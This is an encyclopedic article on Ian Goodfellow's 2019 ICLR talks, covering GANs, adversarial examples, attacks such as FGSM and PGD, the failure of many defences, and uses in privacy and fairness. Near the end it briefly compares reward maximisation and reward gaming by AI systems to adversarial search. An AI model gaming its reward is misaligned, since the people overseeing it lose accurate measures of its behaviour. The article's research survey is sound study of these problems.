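# Ian Goodfellow's 2019 ICLR talk "Adversarial Machine Learning"

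## Adversarial examples and adversarial networks before the talk, 2013 to early 2019

Ian Goodfellow gave "Adversarial Machine Learning", a 45-minute invited talk, on 7 May 2019 in New Orleans at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main annual machine-learning conferences. The talk surveyed methods in which two or more players adapt against one another, such as two neural networks, or a spam filter and the people who write spam. The day before, at the conference's Safe Machine Learning workshop, Goodfellow had given a more critical talk about attempts to make models hard to fool. Both talks built on about six years of research, much of it his own.

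Goodfellow was lead author of the 2014 paper that introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network generates samples, such as pictures, and a second is trained to distinguish them from real data. He had also co-written several of the first papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has designed to make a model err. According to the biography in ACM's *Adversarial Machine Learning with Ian Goodfellow*, he led a team studying adversarial techniques at Google Brain, a Google research group. He left before the talk, and Apple hired him in March 2019 as director of machine learning in its Special Projects Group, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Special Projects Group Gains Former Google Machine Learning Expert* (2019).

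### Minimum and equilibrium

Goodfellow had also used the title before, for a lecture at the Perimeter Institute in November 2018. That lecture, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Goodfellow, 2018), explained the contrast behind the title. Most learning algorithms adjust one set of parameters (the numbers inside a model) to lower one cost (a number that measures how badly the model is doing). In adversarial machine learning, two or more players each adjust their own parameters to lower their own cost, in competition with the rest. The slides of *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy* (Goodfellow, 2017) summarize the difference as one between finding a minimum, the goal of ordinary training, and finding an equilibrium, the goal of adversarial training in this broad sense. An equilibrium is a state in which no player can lower its cost by changing only its own parameters.

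A toy game shows why the difference matters. One player picks a number a to minimize a × b, while the other picks b to maximize it. The only equilibrium is a = b = 0, but if both players keep taking small steps that improve their own result, they circle that point and slowly drift away from it. A small enough step downhill always makes progress when there is a single function to minimize, but in this game each player's step also changes the slope for the other player.

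Goodfellow also distinguished conflicts that a designer sets up for a useful side effect, as in a GAN, from conflicts that exist anyway, such as the one between spammers and spam detectors. Adversarial examples, which came before GANs, belong at least in principle to the second kind.

### The discoveries of 2013

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. In his 2017 slides, Goodfellow starts their history with a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues on fooling spam filters. Around 2013, deep neural networks started to match human scores on some benchmark tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs. Before that, Goodfellow pointed out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), mistakes were normal, so few researchers were interested in a new way of causing them.

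Two groups then found much the same weakness at about the same time. Both used the gradient, which measures how fast the model's output changes as each number in the input changes. Training normally uses gradients to adjust the model's parameters, but an attacker can keep the parameters fixed and use gradients to adjust the input. In 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues used this approach in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* to test how easily an adversary could evade several widely used classifiers.

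Late in 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, including Goodfellow) showed that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. The researchers found such changes by searching for the one that most increased the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. The second finding is more worrying for security, because an attacker who cannot see inside a target model can build a substitute, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the target.

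Goodfellow says he coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write that paper. In the 2013 paper it referred to small changes to ordinary images, but by 2018 he preferred a broader definition that covered any input an attacker had designed to cause a mistake. His example was a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". Under this definition, an input counts even if the attack fails, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100% and nobody could measure how well a defence worked.

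### Generative adversarial networks, 2014

The contrived kind of conflict arrived in June 2014 with Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator G takes a list of random numbers z and turns it into a sample G(z), for instance an image. A discriminator D takes a sample x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x came from the real data. Their game has a single value function:

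V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E is an average, over real samples in the first term and over random z in the second. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise V and the generator's to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

Each round of training has two steps. First the algorithm draws a batch of generated samples and a batch of real ones, and adjusts D's parameters slightly to raise V, so that D gives higher probabilities to the real samples and lower ones to the fakes. Then it draws fresh random numbers and adjusts G's parameters slightly to lower V. The generator never receives a real image. Only the second term of V depends on G, so G learns about the data only through D's gradients.

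The paper proves that, for a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p is the density of the real data and q that of the generated samples. Against that discriminator, the generator does best when q equals p. D then outputs 1/2 everywhere, and V equals −log 4, about −1.39. The proof that training reaches this point assumes models of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, and real networks meet neither condition.

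Early in training, the fakes are so bad that D rejects them with near certainty, and the second term then gives G almost no gradient to follow. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training G to raise log D(G(z)) instead. With this change, the two costs no longer sum to zero, and Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the pure minimax game as mostly of theoretical interest. Another danger was that G might map many different values of z to the same output, which the 2014 paper called "the Helvetica scenario".

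The first GANs produced only digits, faces and small photographs, which the paper called at least competitive with the better existing models. By 2019 GANs were producing realistic photographs of people who did not exist, and Fortune's *Ian Goodfellow* (2019) also linked Goodfellow's techniques to deepfake videos.

### Why small changes add up

Researchers first guessed that overfitting or the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks caused adversarial examples. In December 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued instead, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, that the networks were too linear.

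A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker can change each value by at most ε, the attack that raises the score most adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. This shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or ε × m × n for n input values with an average absolute weight of m. The shift grows with n even though ε stays fixed.

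A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel, has 150,528 input values. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, the attack shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In a two-class logistic model, which converts scores into probabilities, that is enough to change a 95% probability for the right class into 95% for the wrong one. On a 28 by 28 greyscale image with weights of the same size, the shift would be about 0.03. Random noise does far less damage than an attack because its effects on the score mostly cancel. If every weight had size 0.01, randomly adding or subtracting 1/255 at each input value of the large image would typically move the score by about 0.015.

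Neural networks are not linear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. So Goodfellow and colleagues treated the cost J as if it were linear close to the input x, and applied the same recipe:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

The gradient ∇J is taken with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient calculation, whereas the 2013 attack needed a slow search. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 (on pixel values from 0 to 1) made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The paper's main evidence for the linear explanation was that such a crude attack worked so well.

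### Training against the attacker

FGSM took so little compute that it also made a defence practical. That defence was adversarial training, which from here on has the narrow sense of training a model on adversarial examples made against it, so that it learns to resist them. The 2014 experiments gave equal weight in the training loss to ordinary images and FGSM versions of them, regenerated as the network changed. Error on attacked MNIST digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two control runs.

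Error on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.782% with a larger network and a different rule for when to stop training. But when the defended network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The bigger problem was that the test used the same one-step attack as the training.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by stating which attacks a model should withstand. Security researchers call such a statement a threat model: it sets out what an attacker knows, can do and wants. The usual choice for images is a norm ball, the set of inputs within a fixed small distance of an original input. Under the most common measure of distance, no single pixel value may change by more than ε. With S as the set of allowed changes δ, training becomes a min-max problem:

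min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which looks for the change to an image x with correct label y that makes the loss L as large as possible. The outer part is the defence, which chooses the parameters θ to keep this worst-case loss low on average. The structure matches the GAN game, except that the opponent is a separate search for each image instead of a second network.

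Mądry and colleagues ran that search with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small FGSM-style steps and, after each one, moves the point back into the norm ball if it has left. Such a search could easily get stuck on a weak attack, so they restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, which led them to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This was good evidence, but it could not rule out rare and much stronger attacks.

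A later version of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* compares three ways of training the same large network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
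| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The middle row shows that, at this size of attack, the 2014 approach taught the network to recognise examples made by one attack but gave it no resistance to a better one. Training on PGD examples gave real protection, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by about eight points and still left more than half of the attacked images misclassified. Mądry and colleagues called the result "still far from satisfactory". Entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, have since reached about 70% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images.

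### The state of defences in 2018

Many other defences followed, most with claims of better results. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018. They chose defences that were said to withstand a "white-box" attacker, who knows the model and the defence in full, and left out those that came with mathematical proofs. Their attacks defeated six of the nine completely and a seventh partly, each under the threat model set out in its original paper.

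All seven defences made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the mistakes it would have led to. Some put a step with no usable gradient, such as image clean-up, in front of the network. Athalye and colleagues ran that step as normal but treated it as doing nothing when they computed the gradient, which works because cleaned images look much like the originals. Other defences added randomness, and the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. A third group ran long chains of computation in which the gradient shrank to nothing or became huge, and the attackers rewrote the problem in other variables. The two defences that did not disable the gradient were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a close relative of it, which kept 15% against a weaker attack.

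Goodfellow reviewed the field a few months later in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the written version of a keynote at a 2018 security workshop. He wanted researchers to define the game before claiming success: which moves each side has, what each side's costs are, how much the attacker knows, and who goes first. A defender who goes second can train on the attacks and usually wins. When the defender goes first, the attacker can adapt, and Goodfellow gave this as the main reason the problem remained unsolved.

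He called the norm-ball game a "toy game", useful for basic research because it is clear and hard, and called its results "disappointing". He had hoped that a simple idea would solve the game and carry over to inputs outside the norm ball. Instead, the best results came from training directly on the measure used for scoring, and those results did not carry over. In July 2018, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, made a similar complaint in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

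In the keynote, Goodfellow also compared an undefended image classifier with one that used adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training that he named as the state of the art. The defended model was less accurate on clean images, so it was the better choice only if attacks made up at least about 7.1% of its inputs. He warned that measured accuracy under attack is usually an upper bound, because a smarter attack could lower it. The written version of the keynote is dated 22 June. In July, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reported an attack, allowed by the defence's own threat model, that cut the defended model's accuracy to 0.6%, which also undermined the 7.1% figure.

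In February 2019, less than three months before the ICLR talk, Goodfellow and eight other researchers released *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences properly. They wrote that few defences had withstood attackers who adapt to them, and attributed this in large part to the difficulty of carrying out security evaluations.

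## What the invited talk of 7 May 2019 covered

Goodfellow spoke on Tuesday from 14:30 to 15:15 in Great Hall AD, according to the ICLR (2019) programme. Hinz (2019) reported that more than 3,000 people had registered, and the organisers had given most of that morning's poster session to GANs and most of the evening's to attacks, defences and robustness.

In the talk's abstract, Goodfellow argued that until about 2013 most researchers in machine learning for AI shared one goal, making it work on AI-scale tasks. Once supervised learning (learning from examples that come with the right answer) worked, a "Cambrian explosion" of new research directions followed. His examples were making machine learning secure, making it private, getting it to work for new tasks, and reducing its need for labelled data. The talk mainly surveyed what adversarial techniques contributed to several of these directions,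 and robustness was one subject among many. Goodfellow had covered robustness in more depth the day before, in *The case for dynamic defenses against adversarial examples* (Goodfellow, 2019).

The thesis is best read as a claim about where most of the effort went, because several of the "new" directions predate 2013. Arthur Samuel's checkers program was improving by playing against itself in 1959, and researchers were fooling spam filters by 2004. According to *ICLR 2019 Notes* (Abel, 2019), Cynthia Dwork, who gave a keynote at the same conference, dated the field of algorithmic fairness to around 2010. But few people ask whether a model is fair or private until it is accurate enough to use.

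Mann and a co-author, who both attended, wrote in *ICLR 19 highlights (and all that Jazz)* that the opening of the talk was "a good summary of the themes" of the conference, and that the talk focused on applications of GANs to different areas of machine-learning research. Huyen (2019), in *Top 8 trends from ICLR 2019*, called it a popular talk on GANs and counted about 100 GAN papers at the conference, up from about 70 the year before. Goodfellow was so constantly surrounded by admirers that by the last day he had turned his name badge around. Huyen also heard from people outside the field who could not wait for "all this GAN thing to blow over". The blog Sorta Insightful (2019) reported the same change that Goodfellow described, with fewer papers on slight variants of GANs and more that applied them to other problems.

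### Earlier versions of the lecture

These accounts give the talk's argument but few of its examples. Packt Hub (2019) mostly restated the abstract, and Abel's long notes from New Orleans do not cover the talk. Earlier versions of the talk are better documented. Slides survive from a lecture Goodfellow gave under the same title in San Francisco on 24 May 2018. He also gave a similar keynote in Honolulu on 30 January 2019, at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and Abel (2019) recorded it in some detail in *AAAI 2019 Notes*.

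Both earlier versions of the talk centered on the "Cambrian explosion" and a list of research areas. Goodfellow also showed a slide of research topics in New Orleans, and the topics that Mann and the co-author took from the talk match the earlier list: fairness, accountability and transparency, robustness, efficient use of labels, and adaptation to different domains. The abstract adds security and privacy. Only the earlier versions provide evidence that the talk covered reinforcement learning, neuroscience and the design of physical objects.

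The lecture's examples changed over time. The May 2018 slides include adversarial logit pairing, but Abel's notes from January 2019, six months after an attack broke that defence, do not mention it. So the methods below show what the lecture contained shortly before the New Orleans talk, and some examples may have changed again by May.

### Generating images and designing objects

Goodfellow's Honolulu talk started with image generation, where GANs had made their fastest progress. One of the newest results was BigGAN, a very large GAN that Brock, Donahue and Simonyan also presented at ICLR the day before Goodfellow's talk. Their abstract in the ICLR programme reports results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at 128 by 128 pixels. BigGAN raised the Inception Score, which rewards recognisable and varied images, from 52.52 to 166.3. It cut the Fréchet Inception Distance, which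 measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, from 18.65 to 9.6.

GANs could also translate images from one domain to another, such as from day to night, without matched pairs of training images. CycleGAN, which turns horses into zebras, trains one generator for each direction, each with its own discriminator. A discriminator alone would accept any convincing zebra, even one in a different pose and a different field, so training also penalizes differences between the original picture and the version that has gone through both generators. In an interview with The Batch, Goodfellow named such translation as the one big category of GAN research that he had not anticipated. In Honolulu he also used the horse video to point out that CycleGAN processes each frame separately, so nothing keeps the video consistent from one frame to the next.

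Goodfellow also described uses of GANs beyond pictures. In manufacturing, a company was using them to design custom dental crowns much faster than with the traditional method. He predicted that the fashion industry would also use GANs, to design clothes that suit one person's body and taste.

Another example was designing DNA sequences that a chosen protein will bind to, for which Goodfellow's 2018 slides cite 2017 work by Killoran and colleagues. Their method uses a generator that produces realistic sequences and a second network that predicts how strongly the protein will bind to each one. It keeps both networks fixed and uses gradients to adjust the generator's input until the predicted binding is high.

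This is close to how an attacker makes an adversarial example. If the search could change the sequence freely, it might find one that the predictor scored highly but that no protein would bind to. The generator reduces this risk by keeping the search near realistic DNA, though only a laboratory test can show whether the protein binds. Abel's notes list this work under "model-based optimization", which means using a trained model to search for new data points rather than to label existing ones.

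### Security, self-play and reliability

In the security part of the Honolulu talk, Goodfellow traced adversarial examples to the standard machine learning assumption that data are independent and identically distributed. Under this assumption, every input comes from the same source as the training data, and no input depends on any other. An attacker can violate both conditions. A stop sign covered in graffiti comes from a different distribution than ordinary photographs of stop signs, and an attacker who has found one input that works can keep sending it. The workshop talk centered on this second problem. Goodfellow's explanation also covers attackers who don't rely on the tiny image changes that the linear explanation of 2014 accounted for.

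The defence he described was adversarial training, in a form that Abel recorded roughly as follows:

min over θ of E[ J(x, y, θ) + max over η of J(x + η, y, θ) ]

This is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, plus a first term that rewards accuracy on ordinary inputs. J is the loss and η is the attacker's change.

The oldest example of learning from an opponent came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself, so its opponent is about as strong as it is at every stage. This helps because a player learns little from an opponent who always wins or always loses. Goodfellow's 2018 slides go from Samuel's checkers program to 2017 game-playing systems by Silver and colleagues and by OpenAI.

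GANs could also supply the reward. In Honolulu Goodfellow described SPIRAL, a system that learns to draw by sending brush strokes to a painting program. Its reward is a discriminator's score for how real the drawing looks. Scoring the drawing by its average pixel difference from a target picture, the more obvious choice, would penalize a perfectly drawn digit that is slightly too far to the left. According to Abel's notes, Goodfellow saw the same approach as a way to give robots rewards based on their camera images.

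Goodfellow wanted "extreme reliability" for surgery robots, medical diagnosis and air traffic control. He suggested in Honolulu that models trained to resist attacks might also fail less often in general. The 2018 slides cite a stricter approach by Katz and colleagues (2017), who built a verification system and applied it to aircraft collision-avoidance networks. A user states a property, such as "if another aircraft is this close and approaching from the left, the network never advises turning left". The verifier either finds an input that breaks the rule or proves that none exists.

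The proof is possible because these networks consist of units that output either zero or their input. Once the verifier has chosen which units output zero, the rest of the network is linear, and standard methods can solve it exactly. The difficulty is that 300 units have 2^300 possible combinations, or about 10^90. The system by Katz and colleagues saves work by splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary. Unlike a gradient attack, it cannot miss a failure, but its guarantee covers only the stated property, and the method was practical only for small networks.

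### Learning from few labels

Labels are expensive because people usually have to supply them, while unlabelled pictures are plentiful. Goodfellow's 2018 slides describe two ways an adversary can help a model learn from both labelled and unlabelled data.

The first changes the discriminator of a GAN. An ordinary discriminator gives one answer, real or fake. In work that the slides credit to Odena and to Salimans and colleagues, both from 2016, the discriminator also has to name the class. For handwritten digits it has eleven possible outputs: the digits 0 to 9, and "fake". It then learns from three kinds of example:

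- For a labelled digit, training raises the probability of the correct class.
- For a generated digit, training raises the probability of "fake".
- For an unlabelled real digit, training lowers the probability of "fake", which raises the total probability of the ten digits without saying which of them is right.

The network can also learn from unlabelled examples. Suppose it gives an unlabelled picture a 60% probability of being a 4, 10% of being a 9 and 30% of being fake. When training lowers the "fake" output, it pushes up the score of each digit in proportion to its current probability, so the 4 gets six times the push of the 9. The network becomes more confident in its best guess. This helps if the guess is right, so the method still needs some labels to start from.

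The generator helps by making the discriminator's task harder. To reject fakes that look almost like digits, the discriminator has to learn how real strokes curve and join, and the same features help it tell one digit from another. After training, the user discards the generator and keeps the discriminator as a classifier. In his slides, Goodfellow summarizes the gain as learning to read with 100 labels instead of 60,000.

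The other method, virtual adversarial training, needs no generator. Ordinary adversarial training needs the correct label to work out each attack. Miyato and colleagues (2015) replaced the label with the model's own current prediction. For an unlabelled input x, the algorithm looks for the small change r that alters the prediction most:

r* = argmax over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of D( p(y | x), p(y | x + r) )

Here p(y | x) is the list of probabilities the model gives to the classes, D measures how much two such lists differ, and ε limits the size of the change. Training then adjusts the model to make the two predictions more alike. In Honolulu, Abel recorded the idea that the label should stay the same after a tiny change, even though nobody knows what the right label is.

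If the model's decision boundary between "4" and "9" runs through a cluster of similar pictures, small changes will push many of them across it and the penalty will be large, so training shifts the boundary towards regions with few pictures. For handwritten digits, the gaps between clusters are often also the borders between classes, so a few labels can be enough to identify each cluster's class. If two classes overlap, or if the model has put a whole cluster in the wrong class, the method can make a mistake more stable. Goodfellow reported in January 2019 that the method worked extremely well for learning from partly labelled data.

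### Privacy

In privacy research, the opponent tries to recover the training data from a trained model. If the data are medical records, this matters even when the model's predictions are accurate. The abstract for the 2019 talk lists privacy among the new directions, but only Goodfellow's 2018 slides give the methods.

They begin with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. Take two data sets, d and d′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

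P(M(d) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(d′) in S) + δ

In this formula, ε measures the loss of privacy, not the size of a change to an image. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. An opponent who sees the result therefore learns little about whether that person was in the data. The guarantee holds whatever method the opponent uses, unlike defences that had only worked against the attacks their designers thought of.

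The example in the slides is Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), by Papernot and colleagues (2016). PATE splits the private data into parts and trains one "teacher" model on each. The teachers then vote on the labels of public, unlabelled inputs. The system adds random noise to the vote counts and releases only the winning label. A "student" model learns from the public inputs with these labels. Each person's record is in only one part, so it can change only one teacher's vote. If 200 of 250 teachers agree, one changed vote almost never affects the winner.

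Each label from the teachers still reduces privacy somewhat, so the student should be trained with as few of them as possible. Papernot and colleagues therefore trained students with the GAN method described above, in which the discriminator also predicts the class. GANs improved privacy indirectly, by reducing the number of teacher labels the student needed.

### Domain adaptation

A model trained in one domain, such as simulated images, often does badly in another, such as photographs. Domain-adversarial networks, which Ganin and colleagues introduced in 2015, address this problem with three parts. The first turns each input into a set of features. The second predicts the label from these features, and learns from the domain where labels exist. The third uses the same features to predict which domain the input came from.

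Training improves the domain guesser as usual, but reverses the sign of its gradient before passing it back to the first part, so the features change in the direction that worsens its guesses. If the guesser can do no better than chance, the label predictor cannot be relying on anything that differs between the domains, such as the smooth surfaces of simulated objects.

Making features look identical across two domains does not guarantee correct labels in the new domain. If half of the pictures in one domain show tumours and only a tenth do in the other, such features must have lost some information about tumours.

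Goodfellow also described using GANs to make simulated pictures more realistic. A simulator can produce any number of pictures of eyes, each labelled with the exact direction of its gaze, and a GAN can make the pictures look like photographs without changing that direction. Other researchers had trained robots to grasp objects in simulation and then had them grasp real ones. According to Abel, Goodfellow said in Honolulu that success at such transfers is good evidence that a model generalises reliably.

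### Fairness

Replacing the domain with a person's sex or ethnicity turns the same technique into a method for fairness. Goodfellow cited Edwards and Storkey (2015), who aimed to remove a sensitive attribute from the data a model uses to make decisions.

Deleting the column that holds the attribute is usually not enough. A bank can remove ethnicity from its loan applications, but postcodes, schools and first names may still reveal it. Edwards and Storkey instead trained an encoder, a network that turns each application x into a new representation R. One network uses R to make the decision, for example whether the applicant will repay. An adversary A uses R to estimate the probability that the sensitive attribute S, coded as 0 or 1, equals 1. Training adjusts the adversary to raise

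E[ S · log A(R) + (1 − S) · log(1 − A(R)) ]

and adjusts the encoder to lower it. This is almost the same formula as in the original GAN, with the two groups of people in place of real and generated images. The encoder must also keep R useful for predicting repayment, and a further network checks that R still contains enough information to reconstruct the application. Without these extra goals, the encoder could win by giving everyone the same R.

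The best possible adversary's accuracy limits how much approval rates can differ between the two groups. Suppose a bank uses R to approve 60% of applicants from group 1 and 40% from group 0. Anyone who sees only the decisions can guess "group 1" for each approval and "group 0" for each refusal, and will be right about 60% of the people in each group. In general, a gap of g between the approval rates lets a guesser be right (1 + g)/2 of the time, averaged over the two groups. So if the best possible adversary is right only 55% of the time, no decision rule based on R can produce a gap of more than 10 percentage points, and if that adversary does no better than chance, the gap must be zero.

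The slides give the ideal result as "Final decision does not depend on S". This is guaranteed only with the best possible adversary, but training uses a single network of limited size for a limited number of steps. A stronger network trained later on the same representation may recover the attribute. Defences against adversarial examples had failed for much the same reason, as researchers had tested them only against weak attacks.

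Equal approval rates are also only one definition of fairness. In her keynote the day before Goodfellow's talk, Dwork distinguished group fairness, which compares statistics between groups, from individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for people who are similar with respect to the decision. According to Abel's notes, she warned that natural fairness requirements conflict with one another and that group definitions fail under scrutiny. The adversary enforces a group definition. If repayment rates differ between the groups, a representation that hides the group must also lose some information about who will repay, and someone has to decide whether that loss is acceptable.

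Dwork discussed the same arrangement of encoder and adversary and connected it to domain adaptation. Her example was a tumour detector that works well at Stanford but fails at Harvard because the patients and laboratories differ. A representation that hides these differences might work in both places.

### Interpretability and neuroscience

Goodfellow treated interpretability as an unresolved disagreement between two groups of researchers. Those who build tools for explaining models had found that deep networks work roughly as people would expect. One well-known tool, cited in Goodfellow's 2018 slides, produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect the model's answer. For a picture of a dog, it usually highlights the dog. Those who study adversarial examples had found that models are very easy to fool, and that even linear models behave in counter-intuitive ways. In Honolulu,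 he said the two groups should talk to each other more.

Mądry suggested a way to reconcile these findings in another talk at ICLR 2019, which Mann and the co-author summarized. He argued that models use some features that people can recognise and others that mean nothing to them but still predict the correct label. An attacker can change the second kind without visible effect. On this account, a heat map over the dog can be accurate and still leave out much of what the model is using, so explanations added after training will always be incomplete. Mądry proposed forcing models to use only the recognisable features during training.

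Goodfellow's example from neuroscience was a study by Elsayed and colleagues (2018), who made adversarial images designed to fool many different vision models at once and showed them to people for a fraction of a second. The changes made people more likely to choose the wrong class too. This suggests that the first, fast stage of human vision shares some weaknesses with artificial networks, and that adversarial examples can be used to study the brain. The experiment does not show that people are vulnerable to the same attacks when they have more time to look, because the effect depended on the short viewing time.

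## The workshop talk of 6 May 2019 and the limits of robustness research

The Safe Machine Learning workshop drew around 100 people, as its co-organiser Krakovna (2019) recorded in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, and 14 of its 35 accepted papers were about adversarial examples. In his talk there, "The case for dynamic defenses against adversarial examples", Goodfellow criticised how most of that research measured success. He argued that researchers had concentrated on tiny changes to inputs and neglected a much simpler attack, in which someone finds one input the model gets wrong and submits it repeatedly. He had set out the technical argument two months earlier in *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019), a short paper that proposes a research direction and reports no experiments.

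### The norm-ball game

In the standard robustness test, the norm-ball game, the tester draws a random input from a test set, the attacker alters it within the norm ball, and the model classifies the result. Because the attacker chooses the change but not the starting input, the score is a worst case over changes, averaged over starting inputs.

Goodfellow had helped to introduce this game in 2014. Tramèr (2019), in *Developments in Adversarial Machine Learning*, summarized the criticism in the workshop talk by saying that more than 1,000 papers had followed, but solving the game would still not make machine learning secure. Three months after the talk, Carlini (2019), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, also counted over 1,000 papers on adversarial machine learning, with more than one new paper appearing each day.

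Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of security, because real attackers need not stay within the norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues had shown this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, using the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its own norm ball. When they made large changes to only the background pixels, leaving the digit easy to read, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. They could also fool it without any knowledge of the model by drawing one straight line across the image at a random angle, which took a median of six tries.

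The same paper found no compelling example of a real attack in which the change had to be imperceptible. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock it over. The norm ball is also a poor measure of what people notice, because shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change.

Goodfellow also told the workshop that he was becoming less enthusiastic about worst-case security as a route to general AI safety. The route had seemed plausible because a system that withstands an opponent searching for its worst failure should also withstand bad luck. He still saw one use for the norm ball, as a model of the first steps of reward maximisation. A system that maximises a learned reward function is in effect searching for situations that the function scores too highly, much as an attacker searches for inputs that a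 classifier gets wrong. The first steps of that search stay close to familiar situations, but later steps may move far from them.

A panel at the workshop also compared reward gaming to adversarial examples. Krakovna recorded a warning from the discussion that solutions to near-term problems might not be general enough for long-term ones.

### The test set attack

A model's natural error rate, r, is the share of ordinary, unaltered inputs it gets wrong. In the test set attack, which Goodfellow took from the 2018 paper, the attacker sends ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, then keeps sending that input. The attacker needs no gradients or expertise, only a way to see whether each answer is right.

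Each try hits a mistake with probability r, so the search takes 1/r tries on average. At r = 1% that is 100 tries, and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding a mistake within 300. Over m queries in total, the error rate under attack is about

(m − 1/r) / m

With r = 1% and m = 10,000, the model gets about 99% of the queries wrong. As m grows, accuracy tends to zero for any r above zero. To keep the error rate to 5% over 10,000 queries, the model would need an r of about 0.01%, and over a million queries about 0.0001%. Goodfellow thought that on many tasks even the best possible classifier would have an r above 0.01%.

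Adversarial training does not prevent this attack and can make it easier. In the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues, training on PGD examples raised r from 4.8% to 12.7%, which would shorten the average search from about 21 tries to 8. Defences with mathematical proofs have the same weakness, because a proof that no small change can alter the model's answer does not show that the answer is correct.

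How much this matters depends on whether an attacker can easily search for an input that works and then reuse it. In his paper, Goodfellow considers a guarded building with face recognition, where an intruder wears glasses with a pattern designed to fool the system. Every failed attempt risks arrest, so the intruder can hardly try 100 pairs at the door. But if the system is on sale, the intruder can buy a copy and test the glasses at home.

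A fake-image detector is much more vulnerable. A propagandist can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts, see which ones the detector flags, and spread one that passes. Having passed the detector would even make the image more credible.

At the other extreme, Tramèr gave the example of software that blocks adverts by recognising what they look like. An advertiser would have to design lots of random adverts to use the test set attack, and wants changes that visitors to the website will not notice. The norm-ball game fits this case fairly well, although Tramèr pointed out that a norm ball is only one of many ways to define such changes.

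### Fixed models that guess or refuse

Goodfellow's criticism covered every fixed model, meaning one whose rule for turning inputs into outputs stays the same after deployment. This includes models that choose their answers randomly, with fixed probabilities for each input. If the true class of an input is not such a model's most probable answer, the true class has a probability below 50%, so the model gets that input wrong more than half the time.

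Randomness makes the attacker's job harder. One wrong answer may be a fluke, so the attacker has to send promising inputs several times, estimate how often the model gets each one wrong, and decide when to stop looking for a better one. But once the attacker has found an input that the model gets wrong at least half the time, the model will keep failing on it at that rate for as long as the model is in use.

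Abstention, a model's refusal to answer on some inputs, has a similar limit if the rule for refusing is fixed. Suppose a model refuses to answer nine out of ten of the inputs it would have got wrong. Its error rate r falls from 1% to 0.1%, so an attacker needs an average of 1,000 tries instead of 100 to find an input that the model answers wrongly. Once the attacker finds one, the model answers it wrongly every time.

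### The memorisation defence

A dynamic model is one whose rule for turning inputs into outputs keeps changing during deployment. Irpan, a Google researcher who heard the talk and wrote about it on the blog Sorta Insightful, explained that such a model may change its output probabilities after every input, even when the same input comes back. Goodfellow's paper illustrates the idea with the memorisation defence, which adds a memory to an ordinary classifier:

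1. When an input arrives, the system compares it with all the inputs it has received before.
2. If the input is new, the system stores it and returns the classifier's answer.
3. If the input is a repeat, the system abstains.

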